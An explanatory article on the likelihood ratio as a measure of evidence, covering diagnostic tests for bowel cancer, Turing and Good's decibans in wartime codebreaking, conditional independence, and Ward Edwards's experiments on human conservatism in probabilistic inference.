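# The likelihood ratio as a measure of evidence, from medical diagnosis to confirmation theory

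## What a likelihood ratio is and how it revises odds

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the hypothesis is false or if a named rival is true. A ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the evidence has no bearing on it. Suppose a laboratory finds traces of blood in a patient's stool. Bowel cancers often bleed, but many people without cancer also have blood in their stool. The doctor can use the likelihood ratio to work out how much the result should change the odds that the patient has cancer.

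Physicians have used likelihood ratios since the 1970s to describe how informative a diagnostic test is. Philosophers of science study the ratio, or its logarithm, as a measure of confirmation, the support that evidence gives a hypothesis. Statisticians test hypotheses by computing the ratio for two models of the data and rejecting one model if the ratio passes a set threshold. *Statistics, Likelihood and Evidence* (Rohde, 2004) dates this practice to the early 1930s.

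### From prior odds to posterior odds

In a hypothetical group of 2,030 people, everyone has the stool test. Doctors then examine them all by endoscopy and establish who has bowel cancer.

| | Bowel cancer | No bowel cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Negative test | 10 | 1,820 | 1,830 |
| Total | 30 | 2,000 | 2,030 |

Let H be the hypothesis that a particular member of this group has bowel cancer, and E the evidence that this person's test is positive. Before the test, the probability of H, written P(H), is 30 out of 2,030, or about 1.5%. This is the prior probability, which doctors call the pre-test probability. Here it is the proportion of the group with bowel cancer. Many philosophers instead take a probability to be a person's degree of confidence, but the arithmetic below is the same either way.

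The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. For H, the odds are 30 to 2,000, or 0.015. Odds and probabilities carry the same information on different scales. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) compares them to saying that you have come two thirds of the way and saying that you have gone twice as far as you still have to go. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), and odds of o correspond to a probability of o / (1 + o).

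The likelihood of H is the probability of the evidence on the assumption that H is true, written P(E|H), where the bar means "given". Of the 30 people with cancer, 20 test positive, so P(E|H) is 67%. The technical term is easy to misread because "likelihood" and "probability" are synonyms in everyday English, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the terminology "unfortunate, but now unavoidable". The doctor wants to know P(H|E), the probability of cancer given a positive test, which is 20 out of the 200 people who test positive, or 10%. The two percentages differ because the first divides those 20 people by everyone with cancer and the second divides them by everyone who tests positive.

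A conditional probability can differ greatly from its inverse. About 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, but only 8.2% of Americans that age died that year. People are unlikely to confuse these two figures because they know that most 75-year-olds survive the year. When a disease and its test are unfamiliar, they have no such knowledge to keep them from confusing the two probabilities.

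Bayes' theorem, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, connects the two quantities. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, write the theorem once for the presence of a disease and once for its absence:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(not-H|E) = P(E|not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E)

Dividing the upper line by the lower cancels P(E), the overall probability of a positive test, and leaves

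P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

or, in words, **posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds**. This is the odds form of Bayes' theorem. The posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account.

In the bowel cancer example, P(E|not-H) is 180 out of 2,000, or 9%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 67% divided by 9%, or about 7.4, so a positive test is about 7.4 times as probable in a person with cancer as in a person without it. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.015 by 7.4 gives posterior odds of 0.11. These convert to a probability of 0.11 / 1.11, or 10%, the same figure as the direct count from the table.

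The same derivation works with a specific rival hypothesis K in place of not-H. The ratio P(E|H) / P(E|K) then multiplies the odds of H against K, though both may be false. For a disease that a patient either has or lacks, not-H is usually definite enough to work with. It is much harder to say how probable the evidence is if a scientific theory is false, because a theory can be false in many ways, and each may give the evidence a different probability.

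### Sensitivity, specificity and the two ratios of a test

Medical papers usually report likelihoods under other names. The sensitivity of a test is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 67%. Its specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 1,820 out of 2,000, or 91%. A test with two possible results has two likelihood ratios, LR+ for a positive result and LR− for a negative one:

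LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.667 / 0.09 ≈ 7.4

LR− = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.333 / 0.91 ≈ 0.37

A negative result multiplies the odds by 0.37, which lowers the probability of cancer from 1.5% to about 0.5%. This is the same as dividing the odds by 2.7, so a negative result changes the odds less than a positive one, which multiplies them by 7.4. A negative result is only modest reassurance because the test misses a third of cancers. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, report a convention that a ratio above 10 or below 0.1 is strong evidence in most circumstances, and neither result of this test meets that standard. They also point out that each possible result has its own ratio, even when a test has more than two.

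### The same result in a different patient

Now suppose a patient's symptoms and history lead the doctor to put the probability of bowel cancer at 20% before the test. The prior odds are 0.25. A positive result multiplies them by 7.4, giving 1.85, and the probability becomes 1.85 / 2.85, or about 65%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such patients, 200 have cancer, and about 133 of these test positive. Of the 800 without cancer, 72 test positive. So about 133 of the 205 patients who test positive, or 65%, have cancer.

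The doctor could not have reached this answer by looking up the 10% figure from the original group, because that figure depends on how common cancer was there. If the group had another 2,000 people without cancer, the false positives would double to 360 and the chance of cancer after a positive test would fall to about 5%. Sensitivity is calculated only from people with cancer and specificity only from people without it, so neither would change, and both likelihood ratios would also stay the same. This is why a doctor can apply a likelihood ratio from a published study to a patient with a different prior.

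The transfer assumes that the test behaves in the new patient as it did in the study, but often it behaves somewhat differently. Barlow and colleagues pooled studies of the faecal immunochemical test, a current stool test that measures haemoglobin, in *Novel Technologies for Gastrointestinal Cancer Detection* (2026). Among people without symptoms, with a cut-off of 20 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram, sensitivity was 87% and specificity 95%, which makes LR+ about 17. Among patients who had taken symptoms to a family doctor, with a cut-off of 10 micrograms, sensitivity was 92% and specificity 79%, which makes LR+ only about 4.4. Raising the cut-off for these patients to 150 micrograms increased LR+ to about 13 but missed a third of the cancers. The estimate for people without symptoms is rough, because it rests on four studies and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 56%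 to 97%. A ratio of 7.4 therefore applies to a test at a certain cut-off in a certain kind of patient, and the 65% above depends on that ratio still holding for the new patient.

A likelihood ratio multiplies odds, not probabilities. Multiplying the second patient's 20% by 7.4 would give a probability of 148%. The mistake is easy to miss when the disease is rare, because a small probability is nearly equal to the corresponding odds. For example, 1.5% times 7.4 is 11%, close to the correct 10%. Even a tutorial can be unclear about this. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* (Kallner, 2018) states that the post-test probability equals the pre-test probability multiplied by the ratio, then adds two sentences later that the calculation requires odds.

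Here is what the two results of the stool test do to four different priors, with the ratios held at 7.4 and 0.37:

| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 65% | 8% |
| 50% | 88% | 27% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 77% |

In every row a positive result multiplies the odds by 7.4, but the probability rises by 45 percentage points for the patient who started at 20% and by fewer than 9 for the patients who started at 1.5% and 90%.

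### Evidence, belief and the decision to act

The strength of the evidence is thus distinct from the belief it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* illustrates the distinction with Joe, who is picked at random from a population in which 3% use heroin. Joe tests positive on a test with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. The likelihood ratio is 9.5, higher than that of the stool test. The result raises the probability that Joe uses heroin more than sevenfold, but only to 22.7%, so he is still probably not a user. In the encyclopedia's terms, the *incremental* evidence is strong and the *total* evidence is weak. People who confuse the two, and conclude from a fairly reliable test that Joe must be a user, commit the base-rate fallacy by neglecting how rare heroin use is in the population.

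Weaker evidence can also lead to the same belief if the prior probability is higher. Gerrard, Maeda and colleagues (2023), in *Double faecal immunochemical testing in patients with symptoms suspicious of colorectal cancer*, studied 2,260 patients in south-east Scotland whose family doctors had referred them to hospital with bowel symptoms. All of them had the stool test and then a full investigation, whatever the result. Sensitivity was 84.1% and specificity 77.4%, so LR+ was about 3.7, half the figure in the hypothetical example. But 69 of the patients, or 3.1%, had cancer, about twice the share in the example. The lower ratio and the higher prior nearly offset each other, so the probability of cancer after a positive test, 10.5%, was close to that in the example.

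Separating the likelihood ratio from the prior odds also helps show where people disagree. Two doctors who put the probability of disease at 1.5% and 20% before a positive test will still disagree after it, at 10% and 65%. But if they accept the same sensitivity and specificity for the test, they can agree that the result multiplied the odds by 7.4. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of the main reasons Bayes' theorem is useful is that likelihoods are typically easier to establish, and less subjective, than the probability of the hypothesis itself.

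What to do about the patient also depends on the harms of acting and of failing to act. Rohde imagines a physician looking at a positive result from a test with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%, and lists three conclusions the physician might draw: the patient probably does not have the disease, the patient should have treatment, and the result is evidence that the patient has the disease. All three can be correct at once. The result is evidence of disease whatever the prior probability, with a likelihood ratio of 47.5. The patient is still probably healthy if the prior probability of disease was below about 2.1%. Even then, treatment can be the better choice if leaving the disease untreated would do enough damage.

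Rohde's calculation makes the last condition exact. Treating is better when the posterior odds exceed the extra loss from treating a healthy person divided by the extra loss from leaving a sick person untreated. In *Cognitive Errors in the Diagnostic Process*, Newman and Kohn (2018) describe the same procedure for clinicians, who work out the post-test probability and then compare it with a threshold that balances risks and benefits.

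The United Kingdom has such a threshold for suspected bowel cancer. According to *Combining faecal haemoglobin, iron deficiency anaemia status and age can improve colorectal cancer risk prediction*, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes clinical guidance for the health service, uses a 3% probability of cancer as the basis for its advice on urgent referral. That probability is equivalent to odds of about 1 to 32. By Rohde's formula, the threshold makes sense if failing to refer a patient with cancer is about 32 times as bad as referring a patient without it.

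In the worked example, the patient who started at 1.5% goes to 10% after a positive test and to 0.5% after a negative one. These figures fall on either side of the 3% threshold, so the result decides whether the doctor makes the referral. For the patient who started at 20%, the evidence is just as strong but cannot change the decision. This patient ends at 65% or 8%, both well above the threshold, so the doctor should make the referral whatever the result.

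## Adding evidence on a logarithmic scale

A doctor deciding whether to refer a patient usually has several findings to go on, such as a stool test, a blood count and the patient's age. If each has a likelihood ratio, the doctor can multiply the prior odds by one ratio after another, provided the findings are independent in the right way. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The logarithm of a number, to base 10, is the power of 10 that equals it, so the logarithm of 100 is 2 and that of 1/10 is −1. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the odds form of Bayes' theorem becomes

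**log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio**

On a base-10 logarithmic scale, neutral evidence, with a ratio of 1, adds 0. A ratio of 10 adds 1 and a ratio of 1/10 subtracts 1, so two such findings cancel out. This symmetry is hard to see in the ratios themselves, which range from 0 to 1 for evidence against a hypothesis and from 1 to infinity for evidence in its favor.

The statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the *weight of evidence*. In base 10 its unit is the ban, and a tenth of a ban is a deciban. Ratios of 2, 5, 10 and 20 are worth about 3, 7, 10 and 13 decibans. A positive stool test, with its ratio of 7.4, is worth 8.7 decibans, and a negative one −4.4. The patient with a 1.5% chance of cancer starts at −18.2 decibans. A positive result brings the total to −9.5, or odds of 0.11 and a probability of 10%, as before.

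### Peirce, Turing and Good

*J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) traces the likelihood ratio back as far as Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce added the logarithm in 1878, when he was looking for a quantity to serve as a thermometer for belief. The quantity had to be zero at even odds, grow without limit as the odds approached certainty, and turn negative below even odds. Peirce also wanted the belief produced by two independent arguments for a conclusion to equal the sum of the beliefs that each would produce alone.

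Only the logarithm of the odds meets the last requirement. Suppose two independent methods of answering yes-or-no questions are right 81 and 93 times in 100. When they agree, the odds that they are right are 81/19 × 93/7, or about 57 to 1. In decibans, the two methods contribute 6.3 and 11.2. A person who follows this rule adds up the reasons for a conclusion, subtracts the reasons against it and believes it to the degree that remains. Peirce took the logarithm of the odds that an argument produces, which equal the likelihood ratio only if the prior odds are even. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good therefore credits Peirce with a special case of the measure.

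Alan Turing arrived at the scale in 1940 or 1941 without knowing of Peirce's paper. He was then at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, trying to read German naval messages enciphered on Enigma machines. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) explains that naval operators chose three wheels from eight and could put them in any order, which made 336 arrangements, too many for the codebreakers' machines to search. Turing devised a statistical method, Banburismus, to identify the right-hand wheel. The staff entered weights of evidence on tens of thousands of sheets printed in Banbury, the town that gave the ban its name, according to *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979). Good had been Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941.

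Turing explained the arithmetic in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime paper that became public only decades later. In the first example, Turing uses invented figures to consider whether a certain man died of heart failure, assuming that one man in five does.

| Evidence | Share of men who died of heart failure | Share of men who died of other causes | Likelihood ratio | Decibans |
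|---|---|---|---|---|
| He died in bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| His father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| His bedroom was on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | 10 |

The evidence adds up to 18.1 decibans. The prior odds of 1 to 4 equal −6 decibans, so the total is 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

In codebreaking, the sums had many more terms, often both positive and negative. Turing's next example is a Vigenère cipher, in which a repeating keyword sets how far each letter shifts along the alphabet. If the codebreaker writes the message in rows as long as the keyword, all the letters in a column have the same shift. To test a candidate shift, the codebreaker undoes it and checks whether the resulting letters are common in English. For one column of nine letters, a candidate gave C, Q, W, three S's, O, A and V. In half-decibans, the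 S's together scored 17, O scored 5 and A scored 7, while C and W scored −5 each, V scored −10 and the rare letter Q scored −26. The total was −17, or −8.5 decibans, so the column lowered the odds of that shift by a factor of about 7.

Good introduced the half-deciban into Banburismus so that the staff could write whole numbers instead of entries such as 3.6. Good says this saved a lot of writing and eyestrain. Rounding to the nearest half-deciban lost little accuracy. Good believed that a deciban or half-deciban is about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that people can perceive, but cited no experiment. One deciban moves a probability of 50% to about 56%.

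Good published the scale in 1950 in his book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*. The book credits Turing, but the codebreaking was still secret, and Zabell points out that Good explained the deciban by analogy with the decibel in acoustics and did not mention Banbury. In later papers, Good gave additivity as a reason to prefer this measure of evidence to its rivals.

### The expected weight of evidence

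Turing wanted to estimate how much evidence Banburismus would provide before anyone carried it out. For this purpose he used the expected weight of evidence, which is the average weight over all the possible results, with each result counting in proportion to its probability if H is true:

expected weight if H is true = sum over all results E of P(E|H) × log [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)]

For a person with bowel cancer, the stool test has a 67% chance of giving 8.7 decibans and a 33% chance of giving −4.4, so the expected weight is 5.8 − 1.5, or about 4.3 decibans. For a person without cancer, the chances are 9% and 91%, and the expected weight is −3.2 decibans. The same calculation allows a comparison with the real stool tests studied by Gerrard and colleagues and by Barlow and colleagues.

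| Test | Positive result | Negative result | Average if cancer is present | Average if cancer is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 8.7 | −4.4 | 4.3 | −3.2 |
| Gerrard and colleagues, patients with symptoms | 5.7 | −6.9 | 3.7 | −4.0 |
| Barlow and colleagues, people without symptoms | 12.4 | −8.6 | 9.7 | −7.6 |

All figures are in decibans. The test in the worked example provides more evidence than the Scottish test when the patient has cancer, and less when the patient does not. Barlow and colleagues' figures are much better than those for either test, although their estimate of sensitivity was imprecise.

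The expected weight in favour of a true hypothesis is positive unless the test is irrelevant to it, a theorem that Good attributes to Turing in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*. Evidence therefore moves the odds towards the truth on average, but it can easily move them the wrong way in a single case, as it does for the third of people with cancer in the worked example who get a negative result. Turing also studied evidence whose total weight follows a normal distribution. If the average weight is 16 decibans, a ratio of 40, the standard deviation is about 12. The evidence then comes to less than 4 decibans, a ratio of 2.5, one time in six, and it favours the false hypothesis by more than 100 to 1 about one time in 740.

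If we average the likelihood ratios themselves rather than their logarithms, the stool test's average for people without cancer is 0.09 × 7.4 + 0.91 × 0.37, which is exactly 1 when the figures are not rounded. Turing found that the average ratio in favour of a false hypothesis is always 1, however good the test, because a few large misleading ratios balance the many small ones.

A test can have a high expected weight and still not be worth doing. The stool test has the same expected weight for the patient who starts at 20%, but the result does not affect whether that patient is referred. Good called weight of evidence a "quasi-utility", meaning that it stands in for the value of information but leaves out costs and benefits. A judge stops hearing evidence when more of it would not be worth the time, which depends on what is at stake as well as on the weight so far.

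### When the weights add

Turing's sum of 18.1 decibans rests on an assumption. Among men who died of heart failure, those who slept on the ground floor must be no more and no less likely than the others to have died in bed, and the same must hold among men who died of other causes. In general, the weights of two findings add if the findings are conditionally independent given H and also given not-H:

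P(E₁ and E₂|H) = P(E₁|H) × P(E₂|H)

P(E₁ and E₂|not-H) = P(E₁|not-H) × P(E₂|not-H)

The likelihood ratio of the two findings together is the left side of the upper line divided by the left side of the lower line. It splits into a separate ratio for each finding only if both lines hold.

Findings that meet this condition can still be correlated in the population as a whole. Suppose the 2,030 people in the bowel cancer example take a second test with the same sensitivity and specificity, conditionally independent of the first. About 10% of the whole group test positive on the second test, compared with about 15% of those who tested positive on the first. A positive first result makes a positive second result more probable only because it makes cancer more probable.

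The condition can also hold given H and fail given not-H. Velsko (2013), in *Conditional Dependence in Microbial Forensic Assays*, imagines a defendant accused of sending anthrax through the post. Investigators find traces of the bacterium in the defendant's home and learn that the defendant works in a veterinary laboratory that has handled anthrax. The job does not affect the chance of finding traces if the defendant is guilty, but it greatly raises that chance if the defendant is innocent, since a laboratory worker could have carried the bacterium home by accident. A jury that multiplied the likelihood ratios for the traces and the job would overstate the case against the defendant.

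Double counting is the extreme form of the mistake. Suppose a patient has a 10% probability of disease and two findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 5. If the findings are conditionally independent, the combined ratio is 25 and the probability rises to about 74%. If the second finding repeats the first, as when two notes in the patient's file record the same observation, the combined ratio is still 5 and the probability is about 36%.

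### The chain rule for dependent evidence

Dependent findings still have a combined likelihood ratio. The second factor only needs to take the first finding into account:

P(E₁ and E₂|H) / P(E₁ and E₂|not-H) = [P(E₁|H) / P(E₁|not-H)] × [P(E₂|E₁ and H) / P(E₂|E₁ and not-H)]

This chain rule holds whether or not the findings are independent. On the logarithmic scale, the total is the weight of the first finding plus the weight that the second has once the first is known. Suppose each finding occurs in 50% of patients with the disease and 10% of patients without it. The second factor then depends on how often the second finding occurs among patients who already have the first:

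| Second finding, among patients with the first | Second factor | Combined ratio | Probability, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% with disease, 10% without (independent) | 5 | 25 | 74% |
| 80% with disease, 40% without (partial overlap) | 2 | 10 | 53% |
| 100% with disease, 100% without (repetition) | 1 | 5 | 36% |

Dependence can also make the evidence stronger. If the second finding occurred in 50% of the diseased patients who had the first but in only 2% of the healthy patients who had the first, the second factor would be 25 and the combined ratio 125.

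The chain rule also answers an objection that Peirce raised against adding up reasons. Someone hides one bean from a large bag of black and white beans, and an observer tries to guess its colour by drawing others and replacing each one. If the first twenty are black, the hidden bean is very probably black. If the observer draws 1,010 black beans and 990 white ones, the chance is about even, although black is again ahead by twenty. If each draw were an independent argument, the balance of reasons would be the same in both cases. Peirce concluded that a single number cannot describe a state of belief.

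But the draws are not conditionally independent given the colour of the hidden bean, because each one also changes what the observer should expect of the rest of the bag. If every proportion of black beans is initially equally probable, the first black bean has a likelihood ratio of 2, the second 3/2, the third 4/3, and so on. Twenty in a row have a combined ratio of 21, which makes the probability that the hidden bean is black 95%. The 1,010 black and 990 white beans have a combined ratio of 1.02, which makes it 50.5%. Both figures agree with Peirce's intuitions.

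The trouble in this example arises because the hypothesis "the hidden bean is black" does not specify the proportion in the bag. Good notes that the condition for adding usually requires both H and not-H to be simple hypotheses, meaning that each fixes the probability of every result. Few medical hypotheses are so specific. People without bowel cancer include people with haemorrhoids, who may notice blood and also have a positive stool test, so the two findings tend to occur together even without cancer. Velsko lists other common causes of dependence: both tests may detect advanced disease more easily, or contamination of a shared specimen may make both positive.

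Researchers can look for dependence by giving both tests to the same patients and checking whether the results correlate among those with the disease and, separately, among those without it. Separate studies of each test cannot reveal it. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* gives the example of a doctor who combines a patient's temperature with a laboratory result to diagnose an infection. In general, the doctor needs records that give each past patient's temperature, laboratory result and whether they had an infection. Separate records for each finding are enough only if the two findings are conditionally independent.

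Joint records become impractical with many findings, since ten yes-or-no findings have 1,024 possible combinations. This is a strong reason to assume independence even where it is doubtful. Computer programs that do so often still choose the right category, but their probabilities are less reliable. If a patient's probability of disease is initially 30% and a program counts a finding with a likelihood ratio of 5 twice, it calculates 91% instead of the correct 68%. Disease is the more probable diagnosis either way, but a doctor who treats only above 80% would treat this patient by mistake.

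## Ward Edwards's experiments on judging likelihood ratios

Bayes' theorem determines how far evidence should move a person's odds. In the early 1960s Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, began to measure how far evidence actually moves them. Edwards (1971), in *Bayesian and Regression Models of Human Information Processing*, credited the statistician L. J. Savage, who tutored him in Bayesian ideas and helped him introduce them to psychologists in a 1963 paper. Until then, many people had supposed that humans were good at drawing conclusions from uncertain information, but nobody had a standard of correct performance for comparison.

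The US Air Force paid for the research. Edwards complained in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (1965) that command centres gathered information with sophisticated equipment but processed it as Alexander the Great had, by showing it to the commander and letting him decide. If commanders misjudged evidence in a consistent way, better radar would not correct their errors.

In an early experiment, reported in *Conservatism in complex probabilistic inference* (1966), Phillips, Hays and Edwards showed students dots on a simulated radar display with twelve sectors. The dots came from an enemy attack, friendly activity, meteors or a decoy. The students could see the prior probability of each source and how often each would put a dot in each sector, so they had every number needed to apply Bayes' theorem. Their opinions moved in the right direction but less than the theorem requires, which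 Edwards called *conservatism*. When the correct probability was 0.95 they answered between 0.50 and 0.75, and when it was 0.01 they might answer 0.15.

### The bookbag and poker chip task

The radar task was complicated, so in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) looked for conservatism in the simplest task they could devise. The experimenter chooses a bag of poker chips at random and shows it to the participant. The bag is either mostly red, with 70% red chips and 30% blue, or mostly blue, with the proportions reversed. The experimenter draws a chip, shows it and puts it back. After each draw, the participant states the probability that the bag is mostly blue.

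Suppose the first six chips are five blue and one red. The prior odds of a mostly red bag are 1. A red chip multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and a blue chip divides them by the same number. The red chip cancels one of the blue ones, which leaves four divisions:

odds of a mostly red bag = (3/7)⁴ ≈ 0.034, or a probability of 0.03

The likelihood ratio depends only on the difference between the numbers of blue and red chips drawn. Unlike the draws from Peirce's bag of beans, these draws are conditionally independent, because each hypothesis gives the exact proportions in the bag.

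Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, used this sequence to explain why people's estimates should be judged against Bayes' theorem rather than the truth. Suppose the bag is mostly red, and after seeing the six chips one person puts the probability of that at 0.45 and another at 0.05. The first person gives the truth a higher probability, but the second uses the evidence far better.

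Participants' estimates fell well short of the standard. Even when the sample had 25 more chips of one colour than the other, which makes the correct probability more than 0.9999, they answered between 0.80 and 0.90. The correct shift was more than 40 decibans, but theirs was 6 to 9.5.

Edwards and his colleagues also calculated an *inferred likelihood ratio* from each participant's answers by dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds. This is the ratio that would justify the participant's change of opinion under Bayes' theorem. Edwards later used it to measure the effect of X-rays on doctors' diagnoses. In the experiments he reported in 1965, students with 70/30 bags behaved as if the proportions were about 55/45, so a chip with a true ratio of 2.33 had the effect of one with a ratio of about 1.2. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (2013), a chapter from 1968 reissued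 online, Edwards estimated that it takes two to five observations to change people's opinions as much as a single observation should.

The students' accuracy depended somewhat on how they gave their answers. In one of the 1965 experiments, five students divided 100 washers between two pegs to show their probabilities, five stated odds aloud, and five set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds. After three draws, the students who stated odds were 43% more accurate than those who used washers, and those who used the pointer were 60% more accurate. Probabilities get squeezed together as they approach 1, while odds have no upper limit. All three groups were still conservative, however. With 60/40 bags, seven of the ten students who answered in odds made a different mistake and gave the ratio of the two colors of chips drawn. For twelve blue chips and eight red ones, that ratio is 1.5 to 1,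 but the correct odds are about 5 to 1.

Phillips and Edwards also paid participants according to how much probability they had given to the correct bag. Under one logarithmic scheme, a probability of 0.9 earned 85 points if it favoured the right bag and lost 232 if it favoured the wrong one. People do best on average under this scheme by stating their honest opinion, whereas under a linear scheme someone who is 70% sure does best by claiming to be certain. The linear payoff brought answers closest to Bayes' theorem, but with considerable overestimation, as one would expect if it encouraged people to exaggerate. Payment improved performance over time but did not remove conservatism.

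The strength of the evidence mattered much more. For twelve people who answered on a logarithmic scale, Edwards gave the power to which they in effect raised the correct likelihood ratio. It was 1.42 for 55/45 bags, 0.52 for 70/30 bags and 0.32 for 85/15 bags. Applying these powers to a single chip gives:

| Bags | Correct ratio for one chip | Ratio implied by the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
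| 70/30 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 85/15 | 5.7 | 1.7 |

The participants responded to a chip in much the same way whether it gave them almost no information or quite a lot, so they overreacted to the weakest evidence and were most conservative about the strongest.

### Misjudging evidence or combining it badly

Psychologists proposed two explanations. According to the *misperception* hypothesis, people underestimate how strong the evidence from each chip is but combine their mistaken ratios correctly. According to the *misaggregation* hypothesis, they judge the evidence from each chip correctly but fail to multiply the ratios together.

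Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, reviewed the evidence for both misperception and misaggregation. The evidence for misperception was that people expect samples from a bag to vary more than they do, and that their revised probabilities are consistent with those expectations. Edwards objected that these experiments asked about samples of several chips, so participants had to combine evidence even to judge how probable a sample was. The evidence for misaggregation came from several teams that asked people to judge the likelihood ratio of each item separately, then multiplied the ratios for them. The products were closer to the correct odds than the odds that the same or similar people reached on their own. Edwards concluded that misaggregation was probably the major cause.

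### A computer to multiply the ratios

Edwards designed the Probabilistic Information Processing system, or PIP, on the principle that if people can judge single items of information but cannot combine them, they should leave the combining to a machine. For each item, an expert judges which of two hypotheses makes it more probable, and by what factor. A computer then multiplies the odds on that hypothesis by that factor.

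Edwards meant PIP for kinds of evidence that have no record of past cases. For example, nobody can count how often Russia launches 25 reconnaissance satellites in three days when it is about to attack. In medicine, doctors can often count how many patients with a disease have a symptom, and he thought such counts clearly preferable to judgement.

To test PIP, Edwards's team invented a world of 1975 and trained students as experts on it. Thirty-four of them completed the experiment, after about sixteen hours of instruction. They worked through 18 scenarios, each with 60 items from radar, spies and satellites. One item, for example, was an estimate from the output of parachute factories and boot shops that Soviet paratroop units had grown by 20% in eight months. There were six hypotheses:

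- Russia and China are about to attack North America.
- Russia is about to attack a European confederation.
- Russia is about to attack the United Arab Republic.
- China is about to attack Japan.
- Some other major conflict is about to break out.
- Peace will continue.

The experimenters first tried to judge the probability of each item under each hypothesis, but could not. One imaginary report described a cake at a diplomatic reception, decorated with a flag and candied flowers. The same report with "edelweiss" in place of "flowers" is less probable whether or not war is coming, because it is more specific. The effect of this irrelevant detail cancels out of the likelihood ratio, so the PIP operators judged ratios instead. They judged five for each item, comparing each kind of war with peace.

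Students in the other three groups had to combine the evidence in their heads. In the system called POP, they revised their odds after each item of evidence, and in PUP they revised a probability. In PEP, they named a fair price for insurance that would pay 100 units if a particular war broke out. Edwards intended PEP to resemble existing practice, in which a commander looks at the information and decides what to do. Every scenario began with odds of 5 to 1 in favour of peace over each war.

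The four systems largely agreed on which way the evidence pointed. The correlations between PIP's final log odds and those of the other groups were all above 0.85. But PIP moved much further. This table shows the final odds of war against peace in the other systems when PIP reached the odds in the first column:

| PIP | POP | PUP | PEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 4.0 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
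| 19 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 to 1 | 1 to 1.7 | 1 to 1.3 | 1 to 1.9 |
| 1 to 19 | 1 to 6.0 | 1 to 4.0 | 1 to 4.2 |
| 1 to 99 | 1 to 11.9 | 1 to 7.7 | 1 to 6.6 |

Edwards calculated these figures from straight lines fitted to the final log odds. His plots stop at 10 to 1 in favour of war, so the top two rows extrapolate beyond the results, and the slopes of the lines are a safer summary. When PIP's log odds changed by 1, POP's changed by 0.42, PUP's by 0.39 and PEP's by 0.27. PIP was therefore about 2.4 times as responsive as POP and 3.7 times as responsive as PEP. The report's abstract rounds the second figure to four, while its introduction gives five, which the results do not support.

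PIP's lead came from moderately informative items. All the groups judged most items nearly worthless, as their training had led them to expect. But PIP operators gave ratios above 2 or below 1/2 six to ten times as often as the other groups' answers implied such ratios.

In a follow-up with eleven of the students, some PIP operators could see the running odds while they judged each new item. Their final log odds moved only about 65% as far as those of operators who could not see the running odds. Edwards inferred that the operators who saw the odds were partly choosing ratios to produce the total they wanted, and he advised designers to hide the running odds from the people judging the evidence.

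### An experiment with a correct answer

The war scenarios had no objectively correct odds. Edwards argued that if several systems agree on the direction of the evidence, the best one needs the least information to reach the conclusion. But by that criterion, operators who exaggerated every ratio would also have looked efficient.

Lawrence Phillips dealt with this problem in a doctoral dissertation, which Edwards included in the 1966 report. Phillips recruited six editors of the Michigan student newspaper and had a computer count how often 30 pairs of letters began or ended the words in their editorials. TH, for instance, was about 12 times as common at the beginning of a word as at the end, and HE about 10 times as common at the end. Each editor estimated these ratios from memory. The editors then imagined that all the beginnings were in one bag and all the endings in another. In each of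 40 sequences, Phillips showed them ten letter pairs from one bag, and after each pair they stated the odds on which bag it was.

Phillips could now compare three things: the correct odds, the product of each editor's own estimated ratios, and the odds the editor stated. The stated odds were extremely conservative. They were typically a twentieth of the correct odds when the letter pairs came from the beginnings of words, and less than a thousandth when the pairs came from the endings. Several editors paid attention mainly to TH and HE and treated most other pairs as almost meaningless.

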